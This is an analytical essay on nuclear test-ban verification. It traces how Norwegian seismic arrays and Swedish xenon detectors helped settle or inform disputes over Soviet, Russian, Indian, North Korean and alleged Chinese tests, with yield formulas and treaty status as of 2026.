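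Long experience did not guarantee the chair of the group. In 2021 NORSAR's head, Anne Lycke, was a candidate, but Norway withdrew her name so that the commission could agree on Erlan Batyrbekov of Kazakhstan. Regional politics is another obstacle. Council seats will be divided among six regional groups, but the group for the Middle East and South Asia has never been able to meet. The commission's chairmanship rotates among the same groups but has never gone to this one.

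### The treaty in December 2026

The network is almost complete. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified as meeting the CTBTO's technical standards (CTBTO, 2026), only four more than in 2021. The uncertified facilities include the four stations without a host country.

The system could identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, this corresponds to a magnitude of about 3.7 in Nevada and 4.2 in Kazakhstan. The network can detect weaker events in most places, but identifying an event is harder than detecting it. The 500-tonne figure presumably does not allow for decoupling.

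Money may be a bigger problem than technology. The annual budget reached about 85 million dollars in 2002 and then rose only with inflation, to almost 130 million in 2021. It is now subject to "zero nominal growth", so it stays fixed and buys less each year. In August 2026 the European Union told Working Group B that it was concerned about this and called on countries to pay overdue contributions without delay. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) summarises the statement, which Norway joined. Old stations need repairs and replacement parts, so a frozen budget could weaken the network even if no state withdraws from it.

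In July Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to enter into force are still missing: those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty now needs one more ratification than it did in 2021.

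Late in 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions, others missile tests, and later statements by senior officials did not clear up the confusion. Trump also accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny. Russia too threatened to resume tests, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

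The threats continued in 2026. In September the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia was still observing its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, according to RT's *МИД* (2026). The ministry was particularly alarmed by American statements about starting to prepare for tests, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said that Russia would respond if other countries tested, and he did not rule out resuming Russian tests, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (2026).

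The United States has taken more limited action. Daryl Kimball, the head of an American campaign group, told a Russian forum in September that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site. The NNSA (2026) says it did this to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests. The treaty allows the experiment because the explosion was not nuclear.

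Since inspections are not available, some officials have looked for substitutes. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the same American agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits could settle some doubts about very small tests, but only if the suspected country consents.

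## Disputes that small-state data helped to settle

Between 1987 and 1998 Norwegian seismologists worked on three disputed questions: whether the Soviet Union had broken an agreed limit on the size of its tests, whether Russia had tested secretly in August 1997, and whether India had really exploded two small devices it announced in May 1998. Each time, seismologists elsewhere reached much the same answer, often from their own data. The Norwegians mostly made the answer more precise or confirmed it independently.

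### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons from the spring of 1976. Nixon had first proposed 100 kilotons, but the Americans raised the number because their defense secretary insisted on at least 150, not for seismological reasons (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both countries said they were observing the limit. In the 1980s the American government nevertheless reported "likely" Soviet violations.

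The dispute was about the yields of the explosions, not whether they had taken place, since stations all over the world can detect 150 kilotons. The upper mantle under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan is older and more stable, so more of the energy gets through and an explosion of the same yield has a larger magnitude at distant stations.

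The formulas that Richards and Zavales quote show how large the resulting error can be. A legal Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have an mb of 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kilotons, which is about three times the limit.

American officials had known of this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States fired an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also carries P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The dispute was therefore over how large a correction to apply to Soviet tests. By the Kazakhstan formula, an error of only 0.1 in the correction would make 150 kilotons look like about 200.

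Several American scientists thought the official estimates of Soviet test yields were too high. Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that recalculated yields showed the Soviet Union complying with the treaty. Evernden and Marsh wrote in *Physics Today* the same year that poor estimates had led to false claims of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine wrote that a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons with the best available correction, but no more than random scatter would produce if every test had stayed within the limit.

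The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* describes the US government's objection that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough. The government preferred CORRTEX, which tracks the shock wave through the rock close to the device and so requires access to the other side's test site. But the treaty already offered a way to improve the seismic estimates. After ratification, each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct test area. Because the United States did not seek ratification, the two sides did not exchange this data until June 1988.

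### What the Lg waves showed

The correction for Kazakhstan varied even within the Soviet test site. After 1976 the largest Soviet tests all took place in an area called Shagan River. Those in its southwestern part had the largest P waves and looked most like violations.

Lg waves offered a way to check yield estimates based on P waves. They stay in the crust, so they avoid the mantle, where uneven rock can focus P waves or spread them out. They also consist of many overlapping waves, so local irregularities tend to average out. The American seismologist Otto Nuttli used paper records to measure Lg waves from Soviet tests and proposed them as a better guide to yield. Ringdal had suggested in 1983 that a digital array could measure them more precisely.

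In *Magnitudes of Large Semipalatinsk Explosions using P Coda and Lg Measurements*, Ringdal and Hokland (1987) compared magnitudes from P waves and Lg waves for 72 presumed explosions at Shagan River. For each explosion, they calculated the average strength of the Lg waves over two minutes at each of NOA's 42 short-period sensors, corrected for noise and averaged the results. In the southwest of the test area, the P-wave magnitude was on average 0.11 higher than the Lg magnitude. In the northeast it was 0.06 lower. The largest tests by P-wave magnitude were all in the southwest, but the largest by Lg magnitude included tests from both areas.

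The simplest explanation was that P waves from the southwest were unusually strong for their yield, but Ringdal and Hokland could not rule out that the Lg waves varied instead. They found the largest tests "not inconsistent" with a 150-kiloton limit, although Nuttli's formulas gave 150 to 200 kilotons for those tests. Ringdal and Fyen (1988) then found an almost identical pattern in Lg records from the Gräfenberg array in West Germany, so the difference did not come from the path to Norway.

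To turn these magnitudes into yields, Ringdal worked with Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who later chaired the design group for the International Monitoring System. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) fitted this formula for Lg magnitude:

mLg = 0.9 log Y + 4.12

The formula for estimating yield from P waves needed a different constant in each part of the test site: 4.17 in the southwest, 4.02 in the northeast and 4.10 in between. A P-wave magnitude (mb) of 6.1 therefore meant about 139 kilotons in the southwest but 205 in the northeast. An analyst who used the middle value everywhere would have put the southwestern test at 167 kilotons and called it a violation of the 150-kiloton limit.

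The constant 4.12 was the weak point, because the open literature discussed the yield of only one explosion at Shagan River. The Soviet Union had fired it in January 1965 to dig a reservoir, and it left a crater with a radius of 204 metres. Soviet engineers had published a rule that the radius is 51 metres times the yield in kilotons to the power 1/3.4, which gives a yield of 4^3.4, or 111 kilotons. Neither NOA nor the German array existed in 1965, so Ringdal and Marshall had to infer the explosion's Lg magnitude. They averaged the results of three methods, which were 5.91, 5.95 and 6.02. The lowest and highest figures differ by about a third in yield. The method was therefore very good for ranking Soviet tests, but its estimates of their actual yields were less certain.

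### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988 each superpower let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one in the southwest of Shagan River on 14 September. Ringdal and colleagues report that NORSAR immediately estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion from its Lg waves.

The estimates for the Soviet explosion depend heavily on the method:

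| Measurement | Magnitude | Yield, kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves worldwide, Nevada formula | 6.03 | about 400 |
| P waves worldwide, Kazakhstan formula | 6.03 | about 130 |
| P waves, corrected for the southwest (Ringdal and Marshall) | 6.03 | 117 |
| Lg waves at NOA and Gräfenberg (Ringdal and Marshall) | 5.97 | 113 |

Independently, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined body and surface waves in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall also cite a range of 115 to 122 kilotons from that paper, which presumably reflects the measurements made at the site.

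NORSAR's history gives a magnitude of 6.9 for the Soviet explosion and 5.1 for the American one, and uses the gap to explain why Washington was worried. Both figures come from the NORESS array alone, which stands on rock that focuses P waves from Kazakhstan and so greatly overstates the magnitudes of explosions there. The worldwide value for the Soviet test was 6.03. By the Kazakhstan formula, a magnitude of 6.9 would mean a yield of more than 1,800 kilotons. For two explosions of 115 kilotons, the formulas predict a difference between the sites of about 0.4, not 1.8, so the American analysts' problem was real but much smaller than NORSAR's comparison suggests.

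Ringdal and colleagues also write that the Lg method proved more accurate than the traditional one. For this explosion, worldwide P waves were about as accurate once Ringdal and Marshall corrected them for the southwest, but they derived that correction from the comparison with Lg.

A better test came in 1989, when Soviet scientists published the yields of many early explosions. Ringdal (1989) compared four large ones from 1969 to 1972 with NOA's records in *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*. The Lg magnitudes lay within about 0.03 of a straight line, while the P-wave magnitudes scattered more than twice as widely. Four points are very few, and the yields came from one of the parties to the dispute. But Ringdal and Marshall had estimated three of these yields before the Soviet figures appeared, and their estimates were only 1 to 16 per cent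 too high:

| Date of test | Estimate, kilotons | Soviet figure, kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1969 | 135 | 125 |
| 2 November 1972 | 167 | 165 |
| 10 December 1972 | 162 | 140 |

For the last of these, Ringdal later found that a smaller explosion a few seconds earlier had slightly inflated the Lg signal.

The same study lists 79 presumed explosions at Shagan River after the limit took effect. Seven have estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The highest estimate, 189 kilotons, is based on P waves alone. Nearly all the excesses are small enough to be measurement errors, and the treaty excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The estimates do not prove that every test was legal, but they show no sign of tests at two or three times the limit.

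Norwegian Lg data therefore added a precise ranking of the Soviet tests and a good explanation of why those in the southwest looked too large, but American seismologists had already concluded that the official yield estimates were too high, and American researchers had pioneered the use of Lg. At NOA's distance of more than 4,000 km, Lg was also measurable only for explosions of about 30 to 40 kilotons or more, which was enough for this treaty but far from enough for a complete ban.

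Some American officials took the Norwegian work seriously. Ralph Alewine of ARPA later published yields for 100 Soviet tests with Ringdal and Marshall. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, used a NORESS record of a quarter-kiloton Soviet explosion in the executive summary of its 1988 report on seismic verification. The office had good reason to trust the record because anyone could check it.

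Seismology's contribution to the political outcome is less clear. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990, after the two governments negotiated extensive new verification rules. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the long delay less to real doubts about verification than to the Reagan and Bush administrations' wish to continue testing. If they are right, better yield estimates removed an argument against the treaty but not the desire to keep testing that had led people to use it.

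### The Kara Sea event

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the CTBT opened for signature, stations recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya. The United States had already noticed renewed activity at the Russian test site there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*. CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the event was a nuclear explosion, RFE/RL reported, and the American government asked Russia for an explanation.

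The suspicion reached the press on 28 August. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister who had admired NORESS ten years earlier, replied that there had been an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea, 60 miles (about 100 km) from Novaya Zemlya. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) says Norway had also voiced the suspicion, but it names no Norwegian source. NORSAR's seismologists describe their part very differently.

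The experimental data centre in Arlington had located the event automatically within hours, a few tens of kilometres from the best later estimate. It had signals from only three primary stations because ARCES, the most useful for this region, was under repair. Early analysis at the centre suggested that the event might have been on land and that its signals resembled those of an explosion.

NORSAR therefore collected records from stations outside the planned treaty network. Finland made its entire national network available, and its station at Kevo, in the far north, recorded the event clearly enough to replace ARCES. NORSAR and the Kola Regional Seismological Centre in north-western Russia then located the event separately and compared results. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal et al., 1997), written by two people from each institution, reports that they soon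 placed it beyond doubt under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. Their final location had an estimated error of about 10 km. When Alewine asked about the event, NORSAR's seismologists could tell him that it had not been on Novaya Zemlya.

The location was the strongest evidence. Russia could hardly have drilled a hole for a bomb under the sea without anyone noticing. The usual tests of an event's source were much less helpful:

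- **Depth:** the data could not show whether the event was shallow or deep.
- **mb:Ms:** the seismologists found no surface waves, and at magnitude 3.5 their absence meant little.
- **P/S ratio:** Ringdal et al. considered it inconclusive.

They then searched for aftershocks by eye and found a second event, of magnitude 2.6, on the beam of the Spitsbergen array. It came from the same area about four hours after the first. Weeks later the Kola centre obtained records from Amderma, a Russian station south of Novaya Zemlya, that showed both events with very similar waves. The second event was too small to meet the Arlington centre's rules for listing, so it would not have appeared in that centre's bulletin.

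An aftershock makes an earthquake more likely but does not prove one, since explosions can have aftershocks too, as North Korea's later did. The search found no more aftershocks in the following two weeks. Ringdal et al. had no evidence of an explosion and thought the location suggested an earthquake, but they did not claim to have proved it.

American seismologists were more confident. Richards and Kim (1997) wrote in *Nature* that within days their colleagues had located the event where it could only have been an earthquake. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a study from an American laboratory, measured the gap between the arrivals of P and S waves at Kevo. By comparing this gap with those from past nuclear explosions, it placed the event at least 80 km east of the test site. Adding data from a station on Spitsbergen put the event under the Kara Sea. Both stations belonged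 to an international network, so American researchers could use records from Nordic territory without going through NORSAR. By the end of the year, FAS (1997), an association of American scientists, reported a strong consensus among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that the event was an earthquake.

Nilsen (1997) reported on 19 September that even a classified US Air Force study had found the event was most likely a small earthquake, about 130 km from the test site. Other American officials continued to call the event unresolved. In October, the Washington Post's *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* quoted a senior Pentagon official who personally thought it was an earthquake. Some officials and scientists told the newspaper that the CIA and policymakers were reluctant to admit a mistake.

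On 4 November the CIA published the findings of an independent panel that included the physicist Sidney Drell and the seismologist Eugene Herrin. The panel concluded that the event was almost certainly neither nuclear nor connected with Russia's work at the test site, though it agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments there in mid-August. It also found that the seismic data could not show for certain whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion.

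The Arms Control Association criticised the statement for casting unwarranted doubt on the treaty. The criticism is fair about the delay, because the American government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test at a place where seismologists had quickly shown that one was unlikely. But the panel's view was close to NORSAR's on the narrower question of whether the seismic waves alone proved that the event was an earthquake.

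The Norwegian analysis, done with Finnish and Russian help, provided an early location and revealed the second event. It did not settle the dispute by itself, because the United States had similar evidence from its own experts and still waited to drop its accusation. It eventually did so, but without the apology Russia had demanded.

### India's undetected tests

In 1998 seismologists faced the opposite problem when India announced explosions that nobody could find. India said it had fired three nuclear devices at its Pokhran site on 11 May, with yields of 43, 12 and 0.2 kilotons. Two days later it announced two more, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, fired at 06:51 Greenwich time. The Government of India (1998) said in its *Indian government statement on nuclear tests* that the second pair would provide data for computer simulations and had released no radioactivity.

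Stations all over the world recorded the first tests, but the treaty's monitoring stations detected nothing from the second pair. India had not signed the treaty, so the tests did not violate it, but critics of the treaty in the United States seized on the missing signals. *Science* quoted the Center for Security Policy, a Washington group, as saying that states could now be reasonably sure of "getting away with it". On the day of the tests, Physics World's *India tests nuclear bombs* also reported that experts said no network could have detected them.

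NORSAR's threshold monitoring, which calculates the largest event that could have gone undetected, pointed to another explanation. In *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998*, Kvaerna et al. (1998) applied it to 11 stations, four of them Nordic. They used the explosion of 11 May to work out how strong a signal from Pokhran should be at each station. The most valuable station was Nilore in Pakistan, about 700 km from the site, whose data NORSAR had arranged to receive by satellite the year before. NORSAR's seismologists said at the time that Nilore was part of the treaty network, but their later history says that it was not.

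With data from the Nilore station, any event at the announced time could have had a magnitude of at most 2.4, at 90 per cent confidence (rounded to 2.5 in NORSAR's history). Without Nilore, the limit was 2.9. One very good station is enough to rule out a large signal, but listing an event takes three, so the network's ordinary detection threshold depended on the third-best station and was about 3.5 with or without Nilore.

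If the two devices went off together, their combined yield of 0.8 kilotons should have produced a magnitude of 3.8 by the Nevada formula, or 4.4 by the Kazakhstan formula. A magnitude of 2.4 corresponds to only 13 tonnes in rock like Nevada's, and less in harder rock. Even the limit of 2.9 from distant stations corresponds to no more than about 55 tonnes. The result therefore didn't depend on Nilore, although data from that station made it much stronger.

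These formulas are uncertain for such small explosions at a poorly known site. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, the formulas proposed for Pokhran differ by more than a factor of four. But the gap between 13 and 800 tonnes is a factor of about 60.

American seismologists reached the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* published the Nilore record, which shows no apparent signal on 13 May, and put the combined yield below 10 to 20 tonnes. Barker and colleagues, whose study Physics World reported, put the explosions at no more than one five-hundredth of the main test of 11 May, or roughly 30 tonnes. A dozen specialists consulted by *Science* thought the monitoring system should easily have detected the yields India claimed. NORSAR added a limit that combined data from all the useful stations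 and held for several hours around the announced time, so a small error in that time could not explain the missing signal. NORSAR did not discover that the signal was missing, since American researchers also had access to Nilore's records.

The most likely explanation is that the devices produced far less energy than India announced, whether by design or because they failed. India could also have fired them in cavities large enough to decouple the blasts fully from the surrounding rock. That would lower the expected magnitude by about 1.8, to between 2.0 and 2.6, which might have escaped notice. But India announced the tests the same day, so it had little reason to muffle them. Dry, loose ground would also have weakened the waves, but to hide 0.8 kilotons it would have had to make them more than twenty times weaker than Nevada's rock does. Seismic data cannot distinguish between a failed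 test, a much smaller one and no test at all.

Indian scientists rejected the foreign estimates. India's atomic research centre (BARC 1998) questioned whether outsiders could estimate yields at a site they had not calibrated, and defended its own figures for 11 May. It averaged surface-wave magnitudes to get an Ms of 3.62, which gave 58 kilotons by the formula it chose. With the Ms of 3.3 that Bowers and Selby report for the same test, that formula gives about 24 kilotons.

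NORSAR had unusual evidence on the 11 May tests because the NOA array had also recorded India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. As far as NORSAR's seismologists know, no other station has kept good digital records of both. The recorded waves have almost the same shape and are only slightly larger in 1998. Because they travelled the same path to NOA both times, most of the errors caused by local rock cancel out, although the array had received new seismometers in the early 1990s. India had put the 1974 yield at 10 to 15 kilotons. NORSAR estimated 15 to 20 for 1998, far below the 55 that India claimed, but this estimate depends on the accuracy of the 1974 figure. The comparison is probably the most distinctive Norwegian contribution to the dispute.

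NORSAR reported its estimate for 11 May to the Norwegian foreign ministry. The findings gave governments little reason to act, because India had broken no treaty and nobody doubted that it had nuclear weapons. They mattered more in the American debate on the CTBT, where the treaty's supporters could answer that the network had probably not missed any explosion of the size India had announced.

Pakistan tested its own devices on 28 and 30 May. Nilore was not transmitting during the tests, but NORSAR and the Arlington centre detected both using data from other stations.

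## Disputes that the data could not settle

When North Korea announced its first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, stations around the world recorded an explosion of about mb 4.1. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, the yield was between 340 tonnes and 1.7 kilotons. Since a chemical blast of that size would look much the same on a seismogram, proof that the explosion was nuclear had to come from radioactive traces in the air, and Sweden had built one of the best instruments for detecting them.

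### How SAUNA measures xenon

Nuclear fission produces several radioactive forms, or isotopes, of the gas xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks in rock that hold back most other debris. Four isotopes survive long enough to be useful:

| Isotope | Half of it decays in |
|---|---|
| xenon-135 | 9 hours |
| xenon-133m | 2.2 days |
| xenon-133 | 5.2 days |
| xenon-131m | 12 days |

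SAUNA, which researchers at FOI developed, is "one of the key technologies" for detecting traces of such gases, according to the CTBTO's *Executive Secretary meets Swedish Foreign Minister* (2015). It works in four steps:

1. A pump draws in air for about 12 hours. The machine dries the air and passes it over activated charcoal, which holds the xenon.
2. Heating the charcoal releases the xenon. The machine then separates it from other gases, especially radon, whose natural radioactivity would drown the signal.
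3. A sensor measures how much ordinary xenon the sample contains. Air always has about one part of xenon in 11 million, so this shows how much air the sample came from.
4. The xenon flows into a hollow plastic cell inside a sodium iodide crystal. A decaying xenon atom usually emits an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same instant. The plastic detects the electron and the crystal detects the ray. By counting only the decays that both register together, the machine ignores most background radiation.

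SAUNA can detect less than one millibecquerel (one decay every 1,000 seconds) of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air. At that level it also picks up xenon from nuclear reactors and medical isotope plants, so analysts use the proportions of the xenon isotopes to help identify the source. A bomb makes all its xenon in an instant, while a reactor runs for months and the longer-lived isotopes build up. Medical isotope plants irradiate uranium for only a few days, so their xenon is harder to tell from a bomb's.

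After North Korea's announcement, a Swedish team took a mobile sampler to South Korea, collected five air samples near the border between 11 and 14 October, and sent them to Stockholm for analysis. It then ran an automatic SAUNA unit at the same place from November to February to measure the normal level of xenon. Anders Ringbom of FOI and colleagues reported in 2009 that the October levels strongly indicated a nuclear test. The CTBTO's station at Yellowknife in Canada also detected xenon-133 about two weeks after the explosion, and wind models traced it back to North Korea. The United States had already announced the same conclusion on 16 October, based on its own air samples. Sweden's measurement mattered because other scientists could read how the team had made it.

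Stations do not always detect xenon after a nuclear test, however. North Korea's second test, in May 2009, was several times larger than its first, but no station found any radioactive gas from it. A SAUNA unit at Takasaki in Japan did not detect gas from the third test, in February 2013, until 55 days later. Ringdal and colleagues report that the monitoring system detected seismic waves from all six North Korean tests up to 2017. North Korea also announced those tests, but in 2010 a Swedish scientist had xenon measurements with no announcement and, at first, no seismic signal.

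### The xenon of May 2010

Lars-Erik De Geer, a nuclear physicist at FOI, argued in the journal *Science & Global Security* in 2012 that North Korea had secretly tested small nuclear devices in 2010. *Nature* reported that he thought there had been two explosions, in April and May, of 50 to 200 tonnes each.

Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia had detected radioactive xenon or the substances it decays into. The winds had crossed North Korea a few days before they reached each station. De Geer's case rested mainly on three features of the isotopes:

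- **Xenon-135.** Once the gas has separated from other fission products, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 halves about every ten hours. A station on South Korea's east coast found a lot of xenon-135, so the gas had to be fresh.
- **Barium-140.** Filters on Okinawa and near Vladivostok caught barium-140 and lanthanum-140 but none of the other particles that usually come with them. Barium-140 forms from xenon-140, half of which decays in about 14 seconds. De Geer inferred that gas had escaped from the rest of the debris almost at once, as it might through a crack above an explosion.
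- **Lanthanum-140.** Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140 at a known rate, so the proportion of the two works as a clock. In a second paper, in 2013, De Geer used it to argue for a test on 11 May.

De Geer's argument is ingenious, and the barium is hard to explain by an ordinary reactor leak, which would probably have released iodine and caesium too. But each step relies on small amounts of material, and he had to assume how the gas escaped and mixed as it travelled. The isotopes show that fission had recently taken place somewhere upwind, but not that a bomb caused it.

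### The search for a seismic signal

An explosion of 50 tonnes set tightly in rock should have a magnitude of 2.9 by the Nevada formula and 3.5 by the Kazakhstan formula. David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards, seismologists at Columbia University, searched a north-eastern Chinese station's records from five days that fitted De Geer's scenarios, looking for waves similar to those from North Korea's known tests. They reported in 2012 that they had found none, and that no explosion of more than about a tonne set tightly in rock had taken place near the test site on those days.

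This is strong evidence against De Geer's original yields. To escape the search, a 50-tonne explosion would have had to look like one of a tonne or less. That would have required decoupling about as good as the best on record, and a 200-tonne explosion would have required far better decoupling.

In 2015 two seismologists in China, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, reported a signal after all. They matched and added up faint records from several stations and found an event of magnitude 1.44 near the test site, early on 12 May 2010 by Greenwich time. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, and they concluded that it was a nuclear explosion of about 2.9 tonnes. The date was close to De Geer's, but the yield was not close to his, and a chemical charge could also produce an explosion that small.

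Kim, Richards, Schaff and Karl Koch, a German seismologist, then examined the same event and in 2017 classed it as an earthquake. They too relied on the P/S ratio, which works well for North Korea's larger tests. At magnitude 1.44, however, the waves barely rise above the noise, so the answer can depend on which stations and frequencies an analyst trusts. Small earthquakes near the site are also less unusual than they once were. Phelan (2026) reports in *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* that scientists have recorded 1,399 local quakes since testing began, though this total includes the years after the largest test, in 2017.

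Most lists still give North Korea six tests, none in 2010. The earthquake finding removes the seismic support for a seventh but leaves the barium and xenon without an agreed explanation. A very small or well-muffled explosion would fit the evidence, and so might an accident at a nuclear facility. Such an explosion seems less likely than it did in 2012, because the seismic search has since made the explosions De Geer first proposed very hard to believe.

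### The American charge against China

The second dispute began with a seismic signal but no detected xenon. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (Michigan Public, 2026). He said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons.

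*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the first direct U.S. accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. In 2019 the United States had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. China called the new charge completely groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

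Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence eleven days later. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, about 450 miles (720 km) away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The distance fits the array at Makanchi, which the nuclear powers upgraded in 1996 to watch Lop Nor.

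On 23 February Yeaw told the conference in Geneva, more cautiously, that the event was "a probable explosion". Yeaw said the signals indicated a single blast and were not typical of mining, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Mines usually fire a series of charges a fraction of a second apart.

### What Vienna and Kjeller found

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had answered DiNanno on the day of the first speech. He said the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time, and that closer analysis had not changed this. On 17 February he added that the system had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Greenwich time. The CTBTO said it was "not possible to assess the cause" from these data alone, because both events were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which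 the system can identify an explosion.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement came so much later than the first. The two statements do not contradict each other. Only one station seems to have recorded the signal well, and the Vienna bulletin requires more than one. The raw records were still in the archive when someone had a reason to look at them, unlike NORSAR's tape of the 1979 Ukrainian explosion.

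The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 km apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 km from the test site. In the Kara Sea case of 1997, an offset of that size cleared Russia because several stations had fixed the location to within about 10 km. Here the CTBTO's statement gave no margin of error, and a location that depends mostly on one distant station could be far off. The coordinates therefore do little to clear China, and the United States cannot show that the event came from the test site.

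NORSAR published its own analysis on 19 February. It had found a small signal from the region at 09:18 whose P waves were strong relative to its S waves, a pattern that can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look similar, "particularly when observations are limited to a single high-quality station". It could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Ben Dando, who heads its verification work, had told Brumfiel two days earlier that the evidence was not strong or conclusive.

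NORSAR's caution is well founded, because local rock affects the P/S ratio and analysts with only one station cannot average out that effect. They can still compare the signal with older events on the same path, as Yeaw said the Americans had done, but this works well only if those events were close to the new one.

A second signal in the trace that the United States released may be another complication. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist who has studied events at Lop Nor, pointed it out in a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. It came about ten seconds before the signal that the Americans had treated as the first P wave, and from a similar direction. If the two signals came from separate events, the description of one isolated blast would need more justification. If they came from the same event, the Americans may have compared the wrong part of the record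 with past earthquakes. Gibbons had not drawn a conclusion when the blog quoted him.

Larger events in the area are much easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines an mb 4.8 event near the test site and finds that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests. The event's ground motion was more than 100 times as strong as that of a magnitude 2.75 event at the same distance, and the researchers could use records from central Asia and Alaska.

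### How large an explosion it could have been

If the event was an explosion packed tightly in rock, the Kazakhstan formula gives log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, or about 5 tonnes. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (2.75 − 3.92) / 0.81 = −1.44, or about 36 tonnes. NORSAR's published range, as Osugi reports it, was 3 to 15 tonnes, while Dando had suggested perhaps tens of tons. NORSAR's and Dando's estimates differ in much the same way as the two formulas' results.

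The calculation for a decoupled explosion starts from the magnitude that the same device would have produced without a cavity. If the cavity makes the signal 20 times weaker, it lowers the magnitude by log 20, or 1.3, so the device would have registered as 4.05 without the cavity. Liang cites a 2012 report by the American National Academies that puts the reduction in signal at up to 70 times in salt and 20 to 40 times in other rock. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* (Kitov, 2026) puts it at 5 to 10 times for a long cavity like a tunnel.

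| Signal weakened by | Magnitude without a cavity | Yield, Kazakhstan formula | Yield, Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.75 | 5 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| 10 times | 3.75 | 120 tonnes | 620 tonnes |
| 20 times | 4.05 | 290 tonnes | 1,450 tonnes |
| 40 times | 4.35 | 740 tonnes | 3,400 tonnes |
| 70 times | 4.60 | 1,560 tonnes | 6,800 tonnes |

Liang instead applies the factors directly to the apparent yield. This gives lower results, about 110 to 220 tonnes in hard rock if the apparent yield was 5 tonnes. Dando's estimate for a decoupled test was hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The magnitude is also uncertain, since one station's figure can easily be off by 0.3, which changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5.

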